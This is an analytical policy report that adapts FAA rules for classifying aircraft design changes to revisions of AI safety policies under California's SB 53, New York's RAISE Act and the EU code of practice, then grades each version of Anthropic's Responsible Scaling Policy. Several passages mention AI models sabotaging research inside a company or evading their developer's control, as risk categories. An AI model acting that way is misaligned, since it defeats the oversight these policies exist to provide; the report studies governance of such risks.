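The committee's first report contained 14 recommendations and a request for more time. The FAA answered in July 2025 with questions about definitions, affected areas, exceptions and the documents that record a certification basis. The second report, dated July 8, 2026, gives the range of its new recommendations as A1 to A28, but its summary lists only 27. Most concern the FAA's guidance. Several, including the comparison with a reference design and the removal of later amendments from the test for significance, would need changes to the regulations.

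None of this binds the FAA, because the committee could only give advice. On March 31, 2026, more than five years after Congress passed section 117, the FAA extended the committee's charter to July 15 and was still asking it to evaluate whether new rules were needed. The committee finished a week before the extension ended. The existing regulation was still in force in August, and the FAA would normally have to propose any replacement and take public comment before adopting it.

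The FAA could revise its guidance sooner, and the committee urged it to do so for projects already under way. Acting alone would create a problem for manufacturers, which sell the same aircraft in many countries and want one classification for all of them. EASA had already proposed changes to the European version of section 21.101 in 2024. If the two agencies adopt different definitions, the same modification could be classified as significant in Europe but not in the United States.

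## Translating the aircraft tests for AI safety policies

Aviation regulators disagree about where to draw the lines between classes of change, but they have written criteria, while the law on AI safety policies gives far less guidance. A California law and a New York law impose duties on a developer that makes a "material" modification to its policy, but neither defines the word. A European code of practice applies the same duty to every update, so it needs no such definition. None of the three sorts revisions by their effect on safety, so the tests proposed below are a new adaptation of the FAA's rules and have no legal standing.

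### What the laws require when a policy changes

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) places its strictest duties on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", the law's name for a safety policy. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer sets danger thresholds, applies safeguards and manages risks from using its models internally. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

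The law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out that the law doesn't define "material modification". The law requires a framework to describe any criteria that trigger updates, but a company can say when it will update its policy without saying which updates are material. The law's review process is also unlikely to produce a definition. From 2027, a state department must advise each year on whether and how to update three of the law's definitions, but all three concern which models and companies the law covers.

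New York's version has almost the same sentence, with the same 30 days, and also leaves "material modification" undefined. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates an office in the state's financial regulator that can write rules to implement the act. That office could probably define the term without new legislation.

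The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that developers can use to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. The chapter covers the most advanced general-purpose models. A signatory that updates its policy must add a changelog with a version number, the date, and an explanation of how and why the policy changed. It must also give the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, unredacted access to the update.

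| | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revisions covered | Material ones | Material ones | All |
| Definition of the threshold | None | None, but an office can make rules | No threshold |
| What the company must produce | New text and a justification | New text and a justification | A changelog, and access for the AI Office |
| Deadline | 30 days | 30 days | Five business days for access, after the company confirms the update |
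| Outside approval | Not required | Not required | Not required |

In all three places, a company can change its policy first and inform outsiders afterwards. In the European code, "confirmed" means only that the update has the approvals the company's own procedures require. The public may also see less in Europe than in California, because a signatory has to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

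The European code is stricter about changes to models than about changes to policies. If a company deliberately alters a model in a way that materially undermines its earlier case for the model's safety, it must complete a new risk assessment before it puts the model on the market. A revised policy needs no such assessment beforehand, although it may govern every model the company makes.

### The policy as a product or as a standard

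An AI safety policy can be compared to either the aircraft or the airworthiness standards. If the policy corresponds to the aircraft, each revision is a design change, and the question is how extensive the change is and who should approve it. If it corresponds to the standards, each new AI model is a changed product, and the question is which version of the policy the model must meet.

Both questions can arise from the same revision. Suppose a developer starts training a model in March under version 3 of its policy, publishes version 4 in June and releases the model in September. Someone has to decide whether version 4 is a minor or a major revision of version 3, and which version applies to the September model. SB 53 requires the developer to comply with its own framework but has no rule for a model that is partly finished when the framework changes.

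The EU's transition period illustrates the policy-as-standard question, with the AI Act's requirements in place of a company's policy. According to the European Commission, general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 must be brought into compliance by their developers by August 2, 2027. This is grandfathering with an end date, which section 21.101 doesn't set.

The protection a transition period gives depends on what counts as the same model. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the Commission dates a model's life from the start of its large pre-training run, the main early stage of training. Further development by the same company doesn't create a new model. A company could therefore improve a model from early 2025 several times and apparently keep the later deadline, much as Boeing kept adding derivatives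 to one type certificate, though the fixed end date limits the benefit to two years.

The FAA's default, that a changed product must meet the latest standards, doesn't transfer well to company policies. Airworthiness standards mostly get stricter, so the latest version is usually the most demanding, but a developer can loosen its policy. If version 4 drops a test that version 3 required, applying the latest version would excuse the September model from the test.

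A better default would be to apply the policy version in force when training began, plus any stricter terms the company adds before release. The FAA's rule on directly related amendments similarly stops applicants from picking only the relaxed standards. However, a developer might have to run a useless test on one more model. It could avoid this by showing that the test would not materially improve safety, which is already a ground for an exception in aviation.

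The duties in California and New York concern revisions, so the tests below treat the policy as the product.

### What a minor revision may not affect

For a safety policy, seven characteristics can replace the five named in the aircraft rule. A minor revision has no appreciable effect on any of the seven. The examples in the table are invented.

| Characteristic | Minor revision | Major revision |
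|---|---|---|
| Danger thresholds | Renumber the danger levels | Let a model give more help with biological weapons before safeguards apply |
| Required safeguards | Change the supplier of identical monitoring software | Replace a filter on all outputs with staff checks of a sample |
| Evaluations | Correct a misprint in a test question | Test every four months instead of every three |
| Models covered | Update product names | Exclude models that only employees use |
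| Who decides | Record a new title for the same post | Move release decisions from the board to the chief executive |
| Disclosure | Move test results to another web page | Publish a summary instead of the results |
| Conditions for stopping | Correct a cross-reference | Let training continue while safeguards are unfinished |

The list also needs a catch-all, like the one in section 21.93(a), for anything else that affects how well the policy manages catastrophic risk. SB 53 has a usable definition of that term. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's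 control.

Conditions for stopping belong on the list even though they are not among California's ten topics. A developer could apparently delete a promise to halt training and still have a complete framework under SB 53. Signatories to the European code have less freedom, because the code itself allows them to proceed with a model only if they have found the risks acceptable.

The word "appreciable" caused the FAA a lot of trouble, so it needs its own test. A revision could count as appreciable if it might change what the company must do about at least one model: whether it tests the model, which safeguards it applies, whether it releases the model, or what outsiders learn about it. This is similar to how EASA checks whether the old evidence still covers the changed design.

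A company could check this by applying the old and new texts to its past models and the next one it plans, but that would miss some of the most important revisions. For example, if no past model came near the biological threshold, raising it would not affect any of them. The company should therefore add a hypothetical model just above each old threshold and check whether the new text still covers it.

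A revision's class shouldn't depend on how important its subject is. For example, correcting a spelling error in a clause on biological weapons is a minor change. The FAA's 2009 draft mistakenly let the subject's importance decide the class of the thicker fuel-system wire.

Clarifications are harder to sort. Suppose a policy promises to test every model "before deployment", and a revision explains that deployment means release to customers. The company could cite SB 53, which defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. But if the company had been testing models before its own staff used them, the new definition removes a test. EASA treats a clarification of operational documents as minor only if it doesn't change the intent, and this revision arguably does.

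### When a major revision becomes significant

The three automatic criteria for a significant aircraft change all have counterparts in a safety policy.

The general configuration of a policy is how its parts depend on each other. In a simple policy, if a test detects a dangerous capability, certain safeguards become compulsory and the company can't release the model until they are ready. A revision could keep the tests and the list of safeguards but make the results only one factor in a management decision. The policy would then work differently, even though most of its wording might stay the same.

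In an AI safety policy, the principles of construction are the kinds of commitment it contains, such as firm promises, numerical limits or statements of intent. Replacing "will" with "aims to" in one clause on reporting is probably a major revision but not a significant one. Doing so throughout the document is significant because it weakens the whole policy, a little like building the same airframe from a different material. A vague policy should also satisfy California's law more easily than New York's, because California's requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York's requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one.

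Assumptions are the hardest of the three to translate because companies often leave them unstated. A company might assume that its tests can reveal what a model can do, or that employees will review everything the model does. The European code partly solves this by requiring each signatory to estimate when its models will exceed the highest danger level they have already reached, and to state the assumptions behind the estimate. In its report on each model, the signatory must also list foreseeable conditions under which its case for the model's safety would no longer hold. If policies included a similar list, an outsider could check revisions against it.

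The FAA applies section 21.101 when someone asks to change a design, but an AI safety policy can become inadequate without any revision because the models it governs keep changing. The two state laws rely on a yearly review to catch this. Signatories to the European code must reassess their policies at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think a policy's adequacy "has been or will be materially undermined". The grounds include weaker safeguards, new methods of developing models, and serious incidents or near misses, even with another company's similar model. A translated rule should likewise treat a failed assumption as a reason for review, even if the company hasn't proposed a revision.

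If a revision is significant, the company should have to justify every part of the policy it affects against the best current practice, not only against the old text. The angle-of-attack sensors on the 737 MAX show why this should include parts the revision relies on but doesn't change. Suppose a policy has always required some monitoring of how customers use a model, to gather statistics. A revision then allows the company to release riskier models on the grounds that monitoring will catch misuse. The monitoring clause hasn't changed, but a monitoring failure now matters much more.

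The equivalent of a substantial change would be a rewrite so extensive that hardly any of the old justification still applies. The company would then need to justify the whole policy as if it were new.

### Grouping revisions and adding them up

Aircraft makers may prefer to split a project into separate changes, but AI developers often have a reason to combine them, because a new version of a policy can contain dozens of edits and a reader may overlook the one that matters. The FAA's grouping test helps in both cases. Edits belong together if one depends on another or if they serve the same purpose, and the reviewer judges each group separately.

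Suppose a developer raises its threshold for cyberattacks and adds a programme to help software companies fix vulnerabilities. If the programme makes the higher threshold acceptable, the two edits form one group, and the higher threshold is no longer justified if the programme fails. If the edits are unrelated, the programme can't offset the higher threshold. As in aviation, the grouping depends on a purpose that the company itself describes. California's justification and Europe's changelog would at least put that purpose on record.

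Small revisions also add up. If a developer extends the interval between tests from three months to four, then to five, and then to six, each revision adds only one month. Together they double the interval:

4/3 × 5/4 × 6/5 = 2

A company might plausibly claim that each extension was immaterial, but it could hardly claim that all of them together were. SB 53 has no rule for adding up revisions to a policy, but it does have one for adding up the computing power used to train a model. A company must count the original training run together with later fine-tuning and other material modifications, so it can't stay below the 10^26 threshold by dividing its training into stages.

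The safest starting point for a count is the last version that someone outside the company assessed as a whole or, if nobody has done so, the first version the company published. This resembles the international authorities' proposal for a reference type design. A company could restart the count by getting a full outside assessment, but not by just publishing another version. Many edits can't be measured in a common unit, so a reviewer would have to compare the starting version with the new one on each of the seven characteristics. This is slower than adding percentages, but it should be manageable because a policy is far shorter than an airliner's design data.

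The European code's baseline test for models shows how the choice of starting point can go wrong. A signatory can skip outside evaluations for a model that is at least as safe as a "safe reference model". The reference model must have completed the code's full risk assessment unless it was on the market before the code appeared, so an older model can serve as the baseline without that assessment. The signatory must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable.

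The code also lets companies disregard minor increases in capability if they cause no material increase in risk. This is sensible for one step, but if each new model could become the reference for the next, the increases could add up, much as the Model 50's weight did. The code is unclear on whether an assessment shortened by this exemption is complete enough to qualify a model as a new reference.

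### Exceptions for keeping an older practice

An exception would let a company revise one part of its policy without bringing every affected part up to current practice. As under the FAA's rule, the company would have to show either that the newer practice would not materially improve safety or that the effort would be out of proportion to the benefit. It couldn't cite its own lack of money or the cost of rewriting documents.

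Arguments about competitors are harder to judge. A developer might argue that a safeguard is pointless if a rival sells an equally dangerous model without it. Sometimes this is right, and the argument is about safety. For example, the European code exempts a model from its security commitments if anyone can already download a more capable one, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. But a developer that says a safeguard would merely slow it down compared with its rivals is arguing about cost, and every developer could say the same. The developer could reasonably reply that if cautious companies fall behind, careless ones may be left with the most advanced models, but this depends on predictions about other companies that a reviewer can hardly check.

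If an exception depends on a compensating safeguard, the policy should record that safeguard, as the FAA does with cap seals on fuel tank fasteners. The European code similarly lets a company depart from certain listed security measures if its alternatives achieve the same objectives, and requires the company to explain the alternatives in its report on the model.

A good safety record would rarely justify an exception. Suppose a developer has released 20 models without a catastrophe. If every release carried the same independent risk, that record would still be consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a risk as high as about 14 percent per release. The next model is also likely to be more capable than those 20, so even this weak evidence may not apply to it.

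### Whether a revision loosens or tightens

The airworthiness test ignores whether a change makes the aircraft better or worse, because an intended improvement, such as a stiffer wing spar, can also cause problems. This reasoning partly carries over to AI safety policies, so a stricter policy still needs checking. For example, a developer that doubles the number of tests before each release may run each test less carefully, and one that promises to publish everything may help attackers get around its safeguards.

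The direction of a change matters much more for a policy than for an aircraft part. Someone who reads that a company has made a major revision to its conditions for stopping will want to know whether the company is now more or less likely to stop. A test that ignores direction also puts the same burden on a company that strengthens a commitment as on one that removes it, which might discourage improvements. The phrase "material modification" in the two state laws has this weakness, because it covers changes in either direction.

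Aviation already has a remedy in the eCFR's extra labels for changes that may increase noise or emissions. A revision to a policy could likewise receive a "loosening" label if it may weaken any commitment, as in these examples:

| Revision | Class | Loosening? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a cross-reference | Minor | No |
| Publish test results after 31 days instead of 30 | Minor | Yes |
| Test every two months instead of every three | Major | No |
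| Test every four months instead of every three | Major | Yes |
| Replace a fixed test score with the judgement of senior staff | Major, perhaps significant | Yes |

The last revision might make the company more cautious if its senior staff are strict. It still receives the label because they could also be lenient, which the old text didn't allow. The label should also apply to minor revisions, such as the one-day delay, because a reviewer could otherwise lose track of many small delays.

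The label should apply to each commitment separately. Otherwise a company could add two new safeguards, remove an old one and call the whole revision a tightening. The company might be right about the overall effect, but it should argue that in its justification.

One objection is that "may weaken" covers nearly every substantive edit. A policy rule could make exclusions, as the FAA does for its noise label. It could exclude the removal of a test that a harder one fully replaces, or a short departure with a fixed end date. The label would also be a light burden if its main consequence is that the company must state which commitments in the old version are missing from the new one. The rule could require outside review only for revisions that are both loosening and significant.

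### One company in every role

Boeing can argue about which version of Part 25 applies to an airplane, but the FAA writes Part 25. Even manufacturers to which the FAA delegates certification work apply the agency's standards. An AI developer, by contrast, writes its own safety policy, decides whether a revision is material, approves the revision and judges whether its models comply. Wherever section 21.101 requires the FAA to make a finding, the translated test relies on the developer's own opinion unless someone else makes the finding.

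SB 53 makes the problem worse in one respect, because it penalizes a developer for failing to comply with its own framework. The civil penalty is up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the law's $500 million threshold. New York's maximum is $3 million for a repeated violation. A company that expects to miss a commitment can avoid even these penalties by loosening it beforehand and publishing its reasons. Specific promises are easier to break, so the law also gives companies a reason to promise less.

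Both states do, however, prohibit materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. That probably covers the justification a company publishes for a revision, so the company could get into more trouble for misdescribing the revision than for making it.

The European code goes further because it fixes part of a policy's content. Signatories must address four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, they must define measurable danger levels, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. A signatory therefore can't drop one of these risks from its policy without breaching the code. The signatory still chooses where to set the levels and decides for itself whether the risk is acceptable.

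The code also requires policies to be "at least state-of-the-art", which is the nearest equivalent to the FAA's latest amendments. But it defines best practice as what the developers of these models accept, and the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology that goes beyond best practice. If every developer dropped a safeguard, it would no longer count as best practice. The reference to research offers some protection, but a regulator would have to show what the research supports, whereas an FAA engineer can cite a numbered amendment.

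The AI Office is the most plausible reviewer at present, since it can read the unredacted text of every signatory's policy. The experts who chaired the code's drafting expected only 5 to 15 companies to fall under these obligations, and supported expanding the office's safety unit to 100 people. A team of that size could examine every significant revision in some detail. New York's office could also require developers to send it their frameworks. These texts don't explicitly give either office the power to stop a revision from taking effect, so a company that misclassifies one would probably learn of the mistake only after the new policy was in use.

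## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, classified revision by revision

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. It keeps a public change log, so an outsider can apply the translated tests to each revision. Under these tests, none of the eight revisions is minor, although Anthropic called three of them minor.

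### How Anthropic approves and publishes a revision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out the current procedure for changing the policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of implementing the policy, propose a change. The board approves it in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that Anthropic created. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and record the differences in the change log. This publication deadline is stricter than California's, which allows 30 days for a material modification.

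The procedure doesn't sort revisions into classes, so a corrected typo and a complete rewrite go through the same steps, and nobody outside the company approves either. The Responsible Scaling Officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", so Anthropic can reinterpret a clause without revising it. EASA would ordinarily classify a design change as major if it relied on an unpublished interpretation of the standards.

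Since version 3.0, many of Anthropic's specific goals have been in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap rather than in the policy itself. The rule on board approval covers changes to the policy, so Anthropic can apparently rewrite a roadmap goal without the board's approval.

Anthropic also deals with California's legal definitions in separate compliance documents, so the state's requirement to justify material modifications probably applies to those documents and not to the Responsible Scaling Policy. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company's draft AI legislation, called the compliance framework weaker and complained that it has no binding provisions on models Anthropic uses internally. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces his list of criticisms.

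### The nine versions

The descriptions below follow the change log and Anthropic's policy page.

| Version | Effective date | Class | Loosening? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | First version | – | – |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Significant | Yes | Replaces fixed tests and lists of controls with general standards |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | Major | Yes | Adds a weapons threshold and drops a promise to define future tests early |
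| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Major | Yes | Excludes more insiders from the security standard |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Substantial | Yes | Replaces the structure and drops the pledge to stop |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Major | Yes | Settles an ambiguous threshold on the narrower reading |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Major | No | Gives the trust power over outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Major | Possibly | Redefines the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
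| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Major | Yes | Narrows the AI research threshold and shows full reports to fewer staff |

Version 3.4 seems to be the latest. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, checked the policy page on November 12 and found nothing newer than an August risk report.

Version 2.0 kept the general configuration of the original policy, under which Anthropic needed adequate safeguards before it could continue if a model crossed a danger threshold. The revision is significant because it changed the kind of commitment throughout the document. Anthropic replaced tests specified in advance with a required written case that a model was far enough from each threshold, and replaced detailed lists of controls with general standards.

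Some of these changes relaxed rules that Anthropic had just failed to meet. It had finished one round of tests three days past the three-month limit, and the new version extended the limit to six months. It had also not designed its tests in one area to establish the required safety margin, and the new version dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It also said that the short interval had led to rushed testing, which is a reasonable argument for a longer one, although it came from the company that had missed the deadline.

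Readers disagreed about how much discretion the new version gave the chief executive. In the LessWrong forum discussion of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a critic worried that employees would now devise tests as they went along and that the chief executive had a strong incentive to approve the results. Another commenter replied that the old version hadn't fully specified any tests either, and that the chief executive would only accept or reject a written case.

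Revision 3.1 is the hardest to classify. Anthropic's threshold for AI research had referred to AI compressing two years of progress into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, but Anthropic explained that it meant doubling the pace of progress. A model that doubled productivity but sped up progress by only 50% would cross the threshold only on the first reading, so the revision could change what Anthropic has to do. On the policy page, Anthropic called 3.1 a minor update that didn't significantly change the substance, but in the change log it acknowledged "some substantive changes".

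Anthropic's version numbers indicate how large a revision is better than the adjectives Anthropic uses to describe it. The two revisions that received a new whole number are the only two that are at least significant.

### Version 2.2: a footnote about insiders

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The ASL-3 Security Standard covers protecting a model's weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to run the model without Anthropic's safeguards. Version 2.2 amended a footnote about which attackers the standard had to stop.

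The footnote had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic described the new exclusion as covering "both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders". An insider is a company employee, and a state-compromised insider is presumably one whom a government has recruited or coerced.

| Employee who might steal a model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
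| Unsophisticated, with no state involved | Covered | Covered |
| Sophisticated, with no state involved | Covered | Excluded |
| State-compromised, but not highly sophisticated | Covered | Excluded |
| State-compromised and highly sophisticated | Excluded | Excluded |

Anthropic gave a separate reason for each of the two dangers the standard addressed. For chemical and biological weapons, it worried about many people using an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely through a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats the safeguards, than through theft. Few employees could steal a model, so Anthropic thought they didn't add much to the risk. For automated AI research, the danger was mainly that a model might commit sabotage inside the company, which doesn't require theft.

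The argument about sabotage is fairly good. The argument about weapons is weaker, because a thief who publishes the weights also gives many people an unguarded model. Anthropic can often fix a jailbreak, but it can't recall a published model. Theft by an insider may still be too unlikely to justify expensive defences, but the change log contains no estimate of the probability or the cost.

Anthropic called this edit a "minor revision". Under the translated test it is major, because it alters a required safeguard. Anthropic no longer had to protect an ASL-3 model against a skilled employee acting alone, so the edit should also be labeled a loosening. It is not significant, because the policy's structure, its kinds of commitment and most of its assumptions stayed the same.

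Judged by the number of changed words, the revision would have fallen into a much lower class. The phrases that Anthropic quoted and summarised are only a few words long, and they come from a footnote. But the policy's main pledge was to have adequate safeguards, and the security standard defined what was adequate. The footnote therefore reduced what the pledge required, even though the pledge's wording stayed the same. The typo and formatting corrections in version 3.4 may have changed more lines, but they didn't alter anyone's duties.

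Eight days after the edit took effect, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the ASL-3 standard. The timing is consistent with Anthropic relaxing a rule it was about to miss, but engineers are also most likely to notice that part of a standard makes little sense when they are preparing to apply it. A rule requiring a dated justification for each edit, including whether the company could have met the old wording, would help outsiders tell which explanation is right.

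### Version 3.0: the end of the pledge to stop

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened with a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards would keep the risks below acceptable levels. The contents of version 2.1 show the structure that supported this commitment. The company first assessed a model's capabilities, then its safeguards, and then either continued or restricted deployment and further scaling.

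Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has four main parts:

- recommendations for the whole industry, alongside Anthropic's own plans;
- the Frontier Safety Roadmap, with goals for security, alignment, safeguards and public policy;
- Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months;
- governance, such as procedures for employees to report violations.

Version 3.4 still requires Anthropic to delay in two cases. The first is when it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when there is strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have contained the risk and its own measures are worse. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* gave a simpler account, reporting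 that the company would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable one.

These conditions are narrow. "Highly capable" refers only to the threshold for automated AI research, so a model that was dangerous solely because it could help make biological weapons wouldn't trigger either promise. The policy also doesn't require a delay when the evidence about competitors is unclear, which is probably most of the time.

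Any one of the three automatic criteria would make version 3.0 significant, and it meets all of them.

**General configuration.** Previously, reaching a threshold led to compulsory safeguards and then to a decision to continue or stop. Now the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide using a report that weighs risks against benefits. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models would pose much of the danger anyway, version 3.4 also requires approval from the board and the trust.

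**Principles of construction.** Anthropic replaced firm commitments with goals. It describes the items in the roadmap as public goals against which it will grade itself, "not hard commitments". For future models, it also replaced lists of controls with a request for a "strong argument" that the risk is low.

Anthropic abandoned the old policy's assumptions that it could tell when a model had crossed a threshold and that it should reduce its own risk regardless of what competitors did.

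### Which earlier findings survived

Whether version 3.0 is also substantial depends on how much of the old justification it left intact. Much of the technical evidence survived. The results of earlier tests for weapons knowledge still showed what the models could do, and Anthropic promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. The new policy also didn't invalidate the analysis in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, published two weeks earlier.

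The conclusions were less durable. Under the old policy, a finding that safeguards were adequate meant that they kept the risk below an acceptable level. Under Version 3.0, the question is whether the benefits justify the risk, which the earlier finding doesn't settle. A finding that a model was below a threshold also became much less useful, because Anthropic changed both the thresholds and the consequences of crossing them.

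On balance, version 3.0 is a substantial change, because the case for the old policy doesn't support the new one. That case was essentially that Anthropic would stop if it couldn't make a model safe. With the pledge gone, a reader had to judge the policy afresh, on the quality of Anthropic's reports and the trustworthiness of its managers. An aircraft engineer might object that the tests remained valid and reusable, but the product being classified here is the policy itself.

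Anthropic treated version 3.0 much the same way, calling it a "comprehensive rewrite" and explaining it in a separate announcement. Its policy page offers marked-up comparisons with the previous text for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 3.0, where almost all the text would have been marked as deleted or inserted.

### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' objections

Anthropic (2026) said version 3.0 responded to more than two years of experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings. Its main reason for the revision was a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that "this situation has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

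TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) summarised two further reasons. Tests in biology could neither rule out a high risk nor show one, which made thresholds hard to use as firm limits. The US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in regulation, so a strict federal law was unlikely soon.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gave the most detailed criticism. He argued that people had relied on the old promises and that breaking them would make it harder for laboratories and governments to trust each other in future. He did credit Anthropic with announcing the change before it broke the commitment in practice. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the new approach within the company, defended it on the grounds that the specific commitments had been a mistake from the start and that ambitious goals would work better.

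Both could be right. Withdrawing the pledge could hurt people who joined or supported Anthropic because of it, even if the company should never have made it.

In a second post, thezvi called the new text "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic could change it at any time. Anthropic could also change the old text, and did so with version 3.0. But missing a goal is easier to explain away than withdrawing a firm pledge, which attracts attention and somewhat damages the company's credibility. TuttoTech reported a related worry that risk might now rise gradually without reaching a point that sets off an alarm.

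The roadmap has worked reasonably well so far, though keeping to it will be harder when a goal conflicts with a product launch. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording of old goals, so readers can check whether the company met them. One goal was to build an internal system at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic reported that it had achieved this on October 6, 2026, almost three months early.

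### Would the reasons justify an exception?

The FAA doesn't offer exceptions for substantial changes, so the question matters only if version 3.0 was a significant change rather than a substantial one. Anthropic would then need to show that keeping the pledge either wouldn't materially improve safety or would be impractical.

The collective action argument belongs mainly under the first heading. If competitors would release equally dangerous models anyway, a pause by Anthropic might barely reduce total risk. That could justify an exception for a particular model, once there was evidence about competitors. It doesn't justify removing the pledge for every future model, especially as Anthropic conceded that the problem hadn't yet occurred. A narrower revision could have kept the pledge and let the company suspend it after showing that a pause would be pointless. Version 3.0 instead made a pause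 the choice that had to be justified.

Anthropic could reply that by the time it had such evidence, it might have fallen too far behind to influence anyone, but this reply again depends on a forecast of competitors' behaviour.

The difficulty of measuring biological risk doesn't pass either, because it is a reason to improve the tests or to assume the worst when they are inconclusive. Anthropic had recently done something similar for AI research. When it became hard to rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, the company committed to writing a sabotage report for each new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

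Falling behind competitors is a real disadvantage, but every developer could claim it, so it doesn't make the pledge impractical. The political climate isn't relevant to either ground. It may explain why Anthropic expected no help from regulators, but it doesn't make a safeguard less useful.

### Reaching a threshold without the pledge

The new structure was first seriously tested in November 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered the company's models as of July 15, a week after version 3.4 had revised the threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is met if models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is plausibly responsible for much of a doubling in the pace of progress. Under the July revision, the second condition also requires a trend that seems likely to accelerate further, so a constant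 or slowing pace doesn't count, even if it would have been far slower without AI.

Anthropic concluded that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. The nonprofit evaluator METR had access to a private version of the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by July.

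With a result that close, the exact definition matters a lot. The July revision may not have decided the outcome, because Anthropic's progress was speeding up, not just holding steady. But a company that can redefine a threshold a week before measuring itself against it needs an outside reviewer to check both the definition and the measurement.

On November 9, Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably hadn't met the threshold. The next day, it told investors that the company had, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The compulsory outside review and the promises to delay depend on a "highly capable" model, which version 3.4 defines as one that crosses the threshold. The policy leaves unclear whether a review is already compulsory if the company's rate of progress crosses the threshold but no single model does. The promises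 to delay also cover models that Anthropic will develop "imminently", a word open to interpretation.

On November 30, Anthropic nonetheless paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported. It also introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model for AI research. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that the company would extend the training delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued for slowing AI development but still considered stopping it "both infeasible and undesirable". He described the company's measures as voluntary first steps that it hoped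 to formalise over time.

Supporters of version 3.0 can cite the delay to argue that a company can act cautiously without a binding pledge. But the delay also weakens the claim that acting alone is impractical, at least when the delay is six weeks. Because Anthropic set the length and conditions itself, it can end the delay without breaking a promise.

### Adding up the series

Changes should be counted from the last version that an outsider assessed as a whole. METR reviewed part of a Risk Report, and the annual outside review that version 3.4 requires covers only whether Anthropic followed its procedures. Neither is an assessment of the policy, so the count starts from version 1.0. The table lists the main changes since then and the version that introduced each.

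| Characteristic | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Danger thresholds | Ability to self-replicate no longer triggers stronger safeguards by itself (2.0); AI research threshold narrowed (3.1, 3.4) | Thresholds added for AI research (2.0) and for help to state weapons programmes (2.1) |
| Required safeguards | Detailed controls dropped (2.0); access controls and monitoring accepted for internal use in place of intensive attack testing (2.0); more insiders excluded (2.2) | Plan to log and check all critical AI development work (in the text by 3.4) |
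| Evaluations | Interval doubled (2.0) | Written case needed that a model is far from each threshold (2.0) |
| Models covered | Risk Reports can omit developments from the last 30 days (3.4) | Regular reports include certain internal models (3.0) |
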